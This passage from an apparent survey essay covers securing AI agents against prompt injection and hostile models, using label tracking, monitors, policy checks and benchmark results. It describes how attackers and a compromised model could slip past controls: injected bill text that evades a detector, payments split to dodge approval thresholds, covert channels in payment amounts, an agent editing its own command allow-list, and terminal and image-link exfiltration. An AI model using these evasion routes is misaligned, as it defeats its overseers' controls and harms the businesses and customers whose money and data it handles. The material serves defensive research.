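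*Noninterference* is a stronger property, which requires that secrets make no difference to anything public, including which calls the agent makes. Suppose the planning model reads a customer's record and then forwards one of two public brochures, depending on whether the customer is in debt. Both brochures are in variables labelled public, so a permitted-flow policy that checks only the forwarded data allows either one. No secret text has left the company, but a recipient who knows which brochure signals debt has learned one bit, and the agent might leak the whole record by repeating the process. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because noninterference would in effect forbid every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret. Their model also leaves out the timing and length of messages.

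Garby and colleagues show that noninterference is achievable for agents, with some concessions. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that every program in it has a version of the property. Their version allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes at all. Language models are also random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting states that differ only in their secrets, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of what an outsider sees. Then

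$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) \le \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the statistical distance between the two and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that the program never finishes. If that probability is at most 1 percent in both cases, no event the outsider can observe differs in probability by more than one percentage point.

Designers easily get this wrong without a proof. In CaMeL, another system with a quarantined model, the planning model writes a program and an interpreter tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues found a leak, which I simplify here. The program sets a public variable `rich` to true, and then to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret, and the program can send a public email because `rich` is true. The interpreter tracks only the run that happens,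 which is the difficulty Schneider identified for monitors in general. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that the current implementation can miss such dependencies.

### Labels and a hostile model

Costa and colleagues treat the language models as trusted parts of the system. In effect, FIDES relies on the planning model to work for the user until it reads something untrusted, and relies on nothing about it afterwards. This is sensible for a model that an outsider may deceive, but a hostile model can work against the user before it has read any email.

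The trusted-action policy then gives no protection. If the context contains only the user's request, it is labeled trusted, and so is whatever the model writes next, including an account number it made up. The label means only that no outsider's text has influenced the call, so the user may still not have wanted it.

The permitted-flow policy is much more secure against a hostile model because ordinary code computes the labels. A model that has read a customer record cannot remove the secret label from its output, even by rewording the record, so it cannot email the text to an outsider. It can still leak information through its choices, as with the brochures.

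But the operator has to apply this policy without exceptions, which Costa and colleagues did not do in their experiments. They allowed the model to send an email if the call satisfied *either* policy, reasoning that a user may well want to share a secret and that a call from a trusted context reflects the user's wishes. A hostile model could use that exception to read a customer record from the company's own trusted database and email it to anyone.

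| Property | Deceived model | Hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| The day's payments stay within the cap | Holds | Holds |
| Money goes only to accounts in the supplier file | Holds if the policy checks the account's label | Fails with labels alone |
| Attackers cannot have secret text sent to them | Holds | Holds only if every outgoing call must satisfy the permitted-flow policy |
| Outsiders learn nothing from the agent's choice of actions | Fails | Fails |
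| The amount paid is the amount owed | Fails | Fails |

The designer can fix the second row without using labels. If the payment call takes a supplier number instead of an account number, and the payment program looks up the account itself, no model writes an account number.

Garby and colleagues make a stronger claim for their language. They argue that even a fully compromised model can write only programs that comply with the tools' label checks, as long as those programs contain no endorsement. This is right, but the trusted-action policy still depends on the model behaving, because their language also treats as trusted whatever the model writes before it has read anything untrusted. A hostile model could also endorse anything, unless the surrounding software restricts endorsement.

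It is safer to keep secrets away from the suspect model altogether, because a model that never sees a record has much less information to signal. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an untrusted cloud model writes the agent's programs, and a type system prevents them from passing classified data to the agent's output. Only a local model, which the operator permits to handle that data, reads it.

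### What FIDES stops, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments: office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

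These counts leave out cases that the researchers inspected by hand and considered misjudged. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES succeeded with the checks on. Some of the excluded cases were calls that the policy had in fact blocked, but others were manipulations it doesn't address, such as getting the agent to recommend a particular destination.

The zero is also weak evidence about labelling in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if some AgentDojo attack used it, and an operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. Their payment policy checked the context's label but not the arguments' labels, so the experiment did not test the rule about account numbers in the invoice example. They also left out the restriction to fixed types of answer, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

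The drawback is that the agents completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. The table gives averages, in percent, calculated from the results for each of the four environments.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Basic | On | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES had a higher task completion rate than the basic agent with the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Compared with the basic agent without checks, its rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. Some of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

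Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that an agent without any checks is the wrong baseline. Operators rarely let such an agent act alone, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that asks a person to approve every consequential call. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the policy. The researchers, several of whom had worked on FIDES, also built a successor called Prudentia. It tells the planning model what the labels and policies are, and makes it justify opening a variable before it does so. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

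| Agent | Approvals needed | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

The approval counts are totals over all completed tasks, so an agent can also lower its count by failing at tasks that need approval. The share of tasks completed without approval avoids this problem, and Prudentia has the highest share with GPT-5 and two smaller reasoning models. With GPT-4o, it completes 42.5 percent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES. The gain seems to depend on a model that can plan around the rules. Prudentia was also the most expensive with GPT-4o, at 3.86 cents for an average banking task, compared with 1.54 cents for FIDES and 0.38 cents for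 the basic agent with labels.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to endorse an email instead of approving each action that follows from it. If the email lists ten jobs, one approval replaces ten. However, a user who overlooks an injected line in the email makes the attacker's text trusted for the rest of the session. The experiments could not measure how often this would happen, because no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed the policy and assumed that a person would have approved them.

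## What happens in experiments when the model gives way?

The proofs in the last two sections hold for every model, but they don't show how often real models give way to an attacker or how much legitimate work the rules block. Measuring both requires experiments, which can also compare the rules with the more common remedy of making the model itself harder to deceive.

### Defences that rest on the model

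The most direct of these defences is training. Developers fine-tune the model on documents that contain stray instructions, so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. An instruction hierarchy trains the model to rank the developer's and the user's messages above anything a tool returns. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* lists two related methods. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate fields and trains the model to keep them apart. SecAlign trains the same separation by showing the model which of two answers is better.

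Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and leaves the model unchanged. For example, the software can wrap every tool result in delimiters, and the system prompt can tell the model never to follow instructions between them. In its developers' tests, spotlighting cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on OpenAI's GPT models from over 50 percent to under 2 percent.

A detector is a second model that reads the text before the agent does. Some are small classifiers, such as PIGuard, which scores text by how closely it resembles an injection. The software then deletes any text that scores too high.

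All these defences lower the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose one malicious email succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $k$ emails succeeds is then

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 2 percent, 35 emails give the attacker a better than even chance. A correct payment cap doesn't wear down like this.

Real attempts are not independent. A detector may stop a particular text every time, so that resending it is useless. But an attacker can also learn from the failures and write something better, which raises $p$.

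### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences with methods adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the new attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the defence, ample computing power and help from human experts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that such attacks show which defences can be broken in principle, but are hard to repeat as a standard test. They also point out that all 12 defences tested worked through prompts, training or filters. The study by Nasr and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against relying on the model, but it provides no evidence for or against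 monitors.

AutoDojo is an automated attacker with much less information. It receives only the success rate of each injection, not the identity of the defence. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses the earlier attempts, proposes possible reasons they failed and writes a new one, repeating this six times. Ma and colleagues ran it on three of AgentDojo's environments. The table gives the percentage of 389 attacks that succeeded, first with AgentDojo's fixed text and then with AutoDojo's. CaMeL, which uses a quarantined model and a label-tracking interpreter, represents defences outside the model.

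| Target model | No defence | PIGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 → 52.4 | 0.0 → 28.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 → 34.7 | 0.0 → 4.6 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 10.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9 → 8.7 | 0.0 → 5.1 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.5 |

Some figures fall because the experiment required a newly written injection even where the fixed text already worked well. A real attacker would use whichever worked better. The PIGuard column looks perfect with every model if only the fixed attacks are counted. Spotlighting did far worse here than in its developers' tests, lowering the fixed attack's success on GPT-4o-mini only from 58.6 to 51.7 percent.

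In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. AgentDojo's fixed injection is a message addressed to the AI assistant, and the detector, PIGuard, deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version reads like part of the bill, stating that a verification fee of 0.01 is due and that the payee's account has changed. No sentence looks like a command, so PIGuard passes the text unchanged and the agent pays the attacker. The purchasing agent's suppliers sometimes change banks, so a detector that looked for notices of a changed account would also delete genuine ones.

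### How far newer models resist

The first column of the table also shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in more than half the cases on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but in only one of 389 on Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo raised the count on Haiku to seven. Ma and colleagues separately tested a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fixed attack succeeded against it less than 10 percent of the time with no defence, and never when PIGuard was added. AutoDojo succeeded 8.2 percent of the time against the model and PIGuard together, more often than the fixed attack had against the model alone.

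*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites two larger tests of frontier models. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, 272,000 attacks on 13 models succeeded at rates from 0.5 percent on the best model to 8.5 percent on the worst. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 139 tries on the best model and eight on the worst. In the other test, TRAP, attacks on six models succeeded 13 to 43 percent of the time, so a low rate on one test may not carry over to another.

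Kodathala compared 15 models on eight scenarios in which someone without authority tries to get an agent to use a dangerous tool. Each model faced each scenario five times, and Kodathala counted a refusal only if the model never requested the tool. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused in four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused in three. The ranking means little because, with eight scenarios, one different outcome moves a model's score by 12.5 points. But the spread is too wide to be all noise, and a buyer evidently can't infer a model's resistance from its price.

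Resistance can also depend on factors unrelated to the attack's wording, such as the length of the text around it. In a second experiment, Kodathala placed one instruction to leak data midway through a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens, or word fragments, long, but tried to follow it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens.

aiAuthZ, Kodathala's off-host gateway, blocked every dangerous call in both experiments. In the first, this was certain in advance, as Kodathala acknowledges: the policy reserves the tools for the agent's owner, and the test presented every caller as somebody else. The result confirms that the code works and that the model made no difference. It is no evidence that the policy would suit a real company.

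### Two small models behind four monitors

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar built a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools to put both kinds of defence through the same test. Five tools read content such as emails and web pages, and an injection can arrive through any of them. The other seven have effects, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing the target value of an industrial machine. A separate program checks, independently of the defences, whether an executed call went beyond what the user had asked for.

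The researchers compared four monitors. The weakest checks only that the tool is on an approved list. The next two also check the arguments, one with simple patterns and one more carefully. The strongest grants each task only the actions it needs and has a rule against sending confidential data out.

They first tested the monitors without any model, on 33 harmful calls with disguised arguments. For example, a web address can begin with a trusted name followed by an @ sign, which makes the name a username on the attacker's site. A file path can contain steps that lead out of the permitted folder. The tool list would admit 27 of the 33 calls, the simple checks 18, the careful checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The differences between the first three results come entirely from how thorough the checks are.

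The next experiment used real models as the agent. These were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, small open models with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence. The same model, prompted to act as a classifier, served as the detector. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's call and the percentage in which the attacker's goal was carried out.

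| Defence | 1.5B proposed | 1.5B carried out | 7B proposed | 7B carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 66 | 86 | 86 |
| Warning in the prompt | 65 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool list | 63 | 42 | 88 | 67 |
| Simple argument checks | 67 | 10 | 81 | 21 |
| Careful argument checks | 67 | 9 | 81 | 22 |
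| Task-bound monitor | 64 | 1 | 84 | 8 |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 percent of episodes, and the monitor let through 2 and 12 attacks out of 156. All 14 successful attacks were on the same task. The user asks for a report on a pressure reading, and the injected instruction is to write a false one. The task permits writing the report. Twelve is a thirteenth of 156, so the larger model probably wrote the false report every time. This attack's success rate depended on the model, but the monitor stopped every other attack with both models.

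The figures are low partly because, as the researchers acknowledge, the monitor permits exactly the actions that the judging program counts as authorised. Few operators will have a policy that matches their wishes so well. The near-equal results for the simple and careful checks are also misleading, because these models copied the attacker's arguments without disguising them, so the careful checks had nothing extra to catch.

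Spotlighting with the detector resisted repeated attacks better than the researchers expected. They had assumed that every model-based defence would weaken as an attacker kept trying, until all attacks succeeded. This was roughly right for the warning in the prompt. Combining the measured rates over ten attempts, and letting the attacker choose the best wording, gives success rates of 91 percent for the smaller model and 85 percent for the larger. The same calculation for spotlighting with the detector gives 38 percent for the smaller model and 0 for the larger, which had stopped all 156 attacks.

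The researchers had ranked six kinds of injection by strength and expected obedience to rise with strength, but this assumption also failed. In a separate test, the 1.5B model obeyed half the time when the injection claimed that the document's owner required the action, but only 4 percent of the time when it was a supposedly stronger "urgent system notice."

The detector's zero out of 156 deserves some weight, because the defence is lightweight and the model obeyed 86 percent of the attacks without it. However, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, and all the attacks were fixed texts. Nobody tried to write an injection that the detector would miss, which is how AutoDojo raised PIGuard's figure from zero to 28 percent.

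### A model that always obeys the attacker

Researchers can test a monitor against a hostile model by supplying the harmful calls themselves, without having to persuade a real model to make them. Aljumaily and colleagues did this in a simulation, where the compromised model always obeys and tries every attack in every disguise. Model-based defences fail completely in this test, by definition. The task-bound monitor let some harm through in 23 percent of episodes, but none of it was severe. The harm came from things like false reports and a malicious link in a permitted email, and averaged 0.69 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 10.

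In Muruaga's test, which used AgentDojo, the test software inserted the tool call that the attacker wanted after the agent's first legitimate call, whatever the model had written. The monitor under test records the kinds of action the agent has taken and forbids certain combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending a message outside the company. It also compares each action with a statement of the task that the user's side fixes beforehand.

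With the monitor, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded across 609 combinations of task and attack. Without it, 75 to 100 percent succeeded, depending on the environment. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and that of manipulation, such as planting a false calendar entry, from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's own task. The other four deleted files and succeeded because Muruaga's rules did not forbid reading and then deleting.

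The rules matter as much as the mechanism. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9 percent of the attempts succeeded. Muruaga had written separate rules for each AgentDojo environment and corrected faults in them before the final runs. An operator can't check the rules against future attacks, so would probably leave out a pair or two.

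Inserting one known call is also a much weaker test than the hostile-model test. Muruaga designed 23 further attacks with full knowledge of the monitor, and only one reached a forbidden outcome. It split the reading and the sending between two sessions, which the monitor does not connect. But someone attacking their own design tends to look where they have already thought of a defence. It is more reassuring that Progent, another group's system, also allowed no successful attacks and completed almost the same number of tasks when Muruaga ran it under the same conditions.

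### Reviewers who tire

Some actions are too subtle for a rule, so designers often want a person to approve them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* examines human approval only in simulation. The simulated reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful calls at first. Each earlier request or attempt lowers that rate by 7 percent of its value, and a heavy load of legitimate requests lowers it further.

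When no monitor screened requests before they reached the reviewer, a compromised model that kept asking eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired approved a severe action in 92.6 percent of episodes. This is because, by the formula given earlier, a reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has a 93 percent chance of missing at least one of 25.

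A fixed limit on requests helps because ordinary code can enforce it. If the software refuses every request after the first in an episode, the rate of severe actions falls from 100 to 17.3 percent. With a limit of four requests, it falls only to 73.2 percent.

With the task-bound monitor in place, asking a reviewer to approve the most severe actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful one. Reviewing mild actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 percent, but it interrupted the reviewer more than once for every two ordinary tasks.

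These percentages follow from the numbers the researchers chose for the reviewer, and no people took part. The comparison between the arrangements is more believable than any single figure, because repeated requests will eventually get past any reviewer who makes independent mistakes. The simulation does not address whether a real reviewer could spot a false pressure report.

### Legitimate work that enforcement blocks

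Kodathala also ran the gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Without any defence, none of 20 fixed attacks succeeded against either model. With spotlighting, two succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash, though the increase could be chance. With the gateway, none succeeded, and it blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker.

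But the gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Without an attack, each model's task completion rate fell from 100 to 80 percent, so the test apparently contained only five tasks. As Kodathala says, the gateway was a net loss on these results for a model that already resisted the attack. The purchasing agent's list of 40 approved suppliers would likewise block any genuine new supplier until somebody at the company added it.

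In Muruaga's test of 949 combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person approved the actions that needed only approval. In banking, the strict version lowered the rate from 68.8 to 50.0 percent.

How much such defenses lower task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, Progent lowered the completion rate only from 66.7 to 63.2 percent on AgentDojo, but from 46.7 to 6.7 percent on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. When a request is open-ended, the language model that writes Progent's rules has little to base them on. CaMeL, which had the best record against attacks, completed only 26.3 percent of the AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

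Filters have this problem too. PIGuard cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate from 89.5 to 54.4 percent by deleting text the agent needed.

Enforcement can make a weak model more useful. With no attacker present, Qwen2.5-1.5B made unauthorised calls in 40 percent of episodes. When the task-bound monitor blocked these calls, the model completed 71 percent of its tasks, up from 50 percent. The larger model made no unauthorised calls and completed 99 percent of its tasks with or without the monitor. However, the researchers wrote both the tasks and the rules, so the rules fitted the tasks unusually well.

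### What a robust model adds

The false pressure report is the best argument for making models harder to deceive. The task-bound monitor could not stop it because the user had asked for a report and only the content was wrong. When the researchers added spotlighting and the detector, successful attacks on the larger model fell from 12 to 0, and the model still completed all its ordinary tasks. When the rules permit a harmful action, the model's judgement may be the only automatic defence.

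A robust model also makes the other defences easier to use, because it rarely proposes the attacker's call. The monitor then has less to refuse, and reviewers see fewer harmful requests among the honest ones. Robustness needs no policy, which matters for open-ended work where nobody can list the permitted actions in advance.

These experiments all concern deceived models. Training a model to ignore injected text gives no protection if the model itself is hostile, and a detector built from the same model may fail along with it.

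A low attack success rate and a spending cap can together limit the purchasing agent's losses. Suppose one malicious email in 200 succeeds, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan test, and the company discovers any theft by the end of the day. An agent with access to all 50,000 euros would lose up to 250 euros per malicious email on average. With a cap of 2,000 euros a day, the average loss is at most 10 euros. If an attacker then finds a wording that works every time, the average can rise to 2,000 euros, but the cap prevents further losses that day.

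## What can go wrong with the rule or with the program that enforces it?

The payment cap holds whatever the model does, but the company can still be harmed. The policy may allow a payment it shouldn't, or fail to express what the company wanted. Some route to the money or data may bypass the monitor, and the monitor's software may have a flaw that a capable model can find.

### Harm that the policy allows

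Suppose supplier 17 sends a 1,150-euro invoice for printer paper that it never delivered. The model writes `pay(supplier=17, amount=1150)`, the monitor finds the supplier on the approved list and the day's total within the cap, and the bank pays. This is in-policy harm, which is damage from actions that the policy allows. The false pressure report that got past the strictest monitor in the experiments was another case.

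Adding conditions on the call doesn't help if a genuine invoice for the same amount would have led to the same call and the same stored information, such as the running total. Any rule about amounts, office hours or payment references must then block both payments or allow both.

To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs an input that differs between them and that neither the model nor the supplier controls. Accounts departments compare each invoice with the company's order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The monitor can do the same, and pay only if the order, delivery and amount match and nobody has already paid for that order. It would then reject the false invoice because the warehouse has no record of receiving the paper. This check depends on accurate records. If the agent can create order and delivery records, a hostile model can forge them, so people or other programs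 must write them, using credentials that the agent lacks. Even then, the check fails if a warehouse clerk signs for empty boxes.

Sometimes the information a rule lacks is easy to get. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which endpoint (the address of an online service) it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A rule that compares the reservation's owner with the person making the request would stop the agent from acting on someone else's reservation. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a particular requester, resource and condition, and allowing authority only to shrink when one agent passes it to another.

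A series of calls can also do harm when each call is acceptable by itself. If payments above 1,000 euros need a manager's approval, a hostile model can pay a 1,900-euro invoice in two payments of 950 euros. The monitor can catch this by also tracking the total paid on each invoice. However, Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is designed to keep no record of earlier calls (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*). The surrounding software has to supply any history that a Cedar rule needs.

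Other combinations are harder to foresee. A payment of between 1 and 256 cents has 256 possible values, so it can encode one character of text. If someone at supplier 17 is an accomplice, a hostile model can read a customer record of 100 characters and transmit it in 100 small payments, for at most 256 euros. Every payment goes to a listed supplier and stays within the cap. Secrecy labels would catch the leak, but they would also block legitimate payments whenever the model had needed to look at customer records for an order. It is better for the payment program to take the amount from the order, so that the model doesn't choose it. The model would still choose when to pay, and the timing can reveal a little information.

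In-policy harm grows with what the operator allows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier. Suppose the purchasing company likewise raises its cap from 2,000 to 20,000 euros because the model has become more reliable. If an attacker who gets through always takes the full amount, successful attacks must become ten times rarer to keep the average loss the same, and the loss on the worst day will still be ten times as large.

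### What the company meant

The company's actual wish might be "Pay genuine invoices from our approved suppliers, and ask us about anything unusual." A programmer has to turn "unusual" into a condition that the monitor can compute, such as "more than twice this supplier's average payment". That rule stops the annual insurance premium, which everyone expects, but allows a supplier to raise its invoices by 20 percent every month, which the company would want to know about.

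*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for such translations. Let $N$ be the wish in ordinary language and $P$ the formal policy. They should agree on every action $a$ in every state $x$ that the system can reach:

$$\forall x \; \forall a: \quad N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } x \iff P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } x.$$

The company is exposed to harm if $P$ permits something that $N$ forbids, and the agent can't do its work if $P$ forbids something that $N$ permits. Nobody can directly check whether $P$ matches $N$, because $N$ is ambiguous. Two managers could disagree about whether the insurance premium is unusual, and the wording of $N$ does not settle it. The paper therefore leaves open how to fix the meaning of words such as "sensitive", how to compare $N$ with $P$ reliably, and how to build a translator with a known limit on how far the two can diverge.

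The difficulty is greatest for general assistants. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once, whereas a general assistant gets a new job with every request. The purchasing agent is more like the app, so people can write its policy by hand and test it on last year's payments, after a clerk has marked those that somebody should have questioned. This test will expose ordinary misunderstandings, such as the one about the insurance premium, but not a gap that only an adversary would think of using.

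### Rules that a model writes

Writing policies by hand is slow, so several groups have asked language models to do it. The guarantee then depends on the model that wrote the policy, as it does with the first policy that a model writes in Progent. A hostile model could write a rule that allows payments to a forty-first supplier, and the monitor would enforce that rule as written.

Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and send it back for correction up to three times. A smaller model then judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Cedar's checks are deterministic but cover only form, so a well-formed rule that allows payments to anyone would pass them,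 and only the smaller model could catch it.

Mondl and colleagues tested the translation on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. Another group had written 88 safety rules for the benchmark, with a model's help, and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the same 88 rules, added some constraints from the other group's software, and replayed recorded runs to see which their policy would block. It blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs that had passed the handwritten safeguards. The other seven had never tried to change a record.

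However, the policy also blocked 94 to 100 percent of the ordinary runs that tried to change a record, depending on the agent's setup. Mondl and colleagues count this as a success because they were measuring how much of the written policy the rules cover, not how much work the agents could still do. A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100 percent on their measure. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before it changes anything. A live agent might have taken these steps after a refusal, but the runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond. The results therefore show that the policy is strict, but not whether a hospital would want it.

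Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give the checking program more to do. They describe each proposed call by a fixed set of records, each with a few possible values, such as whether the task permits this tool or whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A model proposes rules about these records, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and earlier attacks. People also write down assertions that no policy may violate. For each assertion $A$, the solver Z3 looks for a combination of record values $r$ and a verdict $v$ such that

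$$\mathrm{Domain}(r) \;\wedge\; P(r,v) \;\wedge\; \neg A(r,v).$$

Here $\mathrm{Domain}(r)$ means that the values are legal, and $P(r,v)$ means that the policy gives them the verdict $v$. If Z3 finds such a combination, the model has to revise its rules. Once Z3 has shown that no such combination exists for any assertion, administrators review the policy and freeze it.

This is stronger than checking the form. If the purchasing company writes the assertion "the monitor never allows a payment to a supplier off the list", Z3 will reject any policy that allows such a payment, however a hostile author words the rules. The company still depends on the author for everything that no assertion covers, and only the administrators' review protects it there.

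ActGov also relies on a language model at run time. Ordinary code fills in most of its records, but the model fills in those that require understanding text, including the record of where an argument came from. Zhang and colleagues restrict the model to a short list of values, which limits the kinds of mistake it can make. But if an attacker's email causes the model to record a bank account as coming from the user, a policy that Z3 has verified will approve the payment. Only rules that rely entirely on records filled in by ordinary code can pass the hostile-model test.

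The measured attack success rates were nevertheless very low. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used half the attack cases to develop the policy and the other half to test it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. The table gives results in percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, and the last two columns show the share of attacks that succeeded.

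| Policy | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDojo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.8 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Developed on the same benchmark | 60.0 | 75.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Developed on the other benchmark | 10.0 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On unfamiliar work, the policy stopped attacks mainly because it blocked nearly every action. Being too strict is probably better than being too permissive, since employees soon notice when a purchasing agent can't make payments, but Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off a policy they find too restrictive. Results also depend on human review and on which model writes the rules. In a separate AgentDyn experiment with no review, fewer rounds and less data, the agent completed 53.3 percent of its tasks under rules written by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only about 30 percent under rules written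 by either of two other models.

The safest arrangement is for people to write the few prohibitions that matter most, like the fixed rules in Progent, and for a model only to further restrict what is still allowed. If people write those prohibitions correctly, a bad proposal from the model can block legitimate work but cannot allow payments to a new payee.

### Ways around the check

Even a perfect policy has no effect on an action that never passes through the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on commercial agents and classifies each by the security principles it violates. In its table, all eleven violate secure information flow, six violate least privilege, three violate complete mediation, two violate the tamper resistance of the trusted computing base, and two violate the principle of allowing for human error.

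The individual cases are more useful than these totals, which are weak evidence of how common each fault is. Ten of the eleven cases come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and the classification is loose. For an attack on the code editor Cursor, the table marks two principles, but the discussion lists four.

One of them, Terminal DiLLMa, is a failure of complete mediation. Some command-line programs print a language model's answer in the terminal, the window where a user types commands. Terminals display most characters but treat certain sequences as instructions. Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make a model produce such sequences, which the terminal then carried out, changing the clipboard or leaking data. The developers had assumed that printing an answer would only display it, so their programs didn't check the answer first.

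Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, had a flaw in its tamper resistance. It kept a list of commands that it could run without asking, and the list was in a settings file that Amp itself could edit. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent add a command to the list and then run it. The check worked as its developers had written it, but an attacker could change the list it relied on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person's approval for any edit.

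The purchasing agent might have a gap like the terminal's. Suppose it emails the finance clerk a summary every evening, and the clerk's email program automatically loads any image that a message links to. A hostile model could put part of a customer record into an image's address, and the clerk's computer would send it out when it loaded the image. A rule about the agent's emails to outsiders would not apply, because the agent emailed only the clerk. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary by a security specialist, argues that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. The writer's team had presented seven cases in which coding tools failed because trusted software outside the restricted area acted on something an agent had produced.

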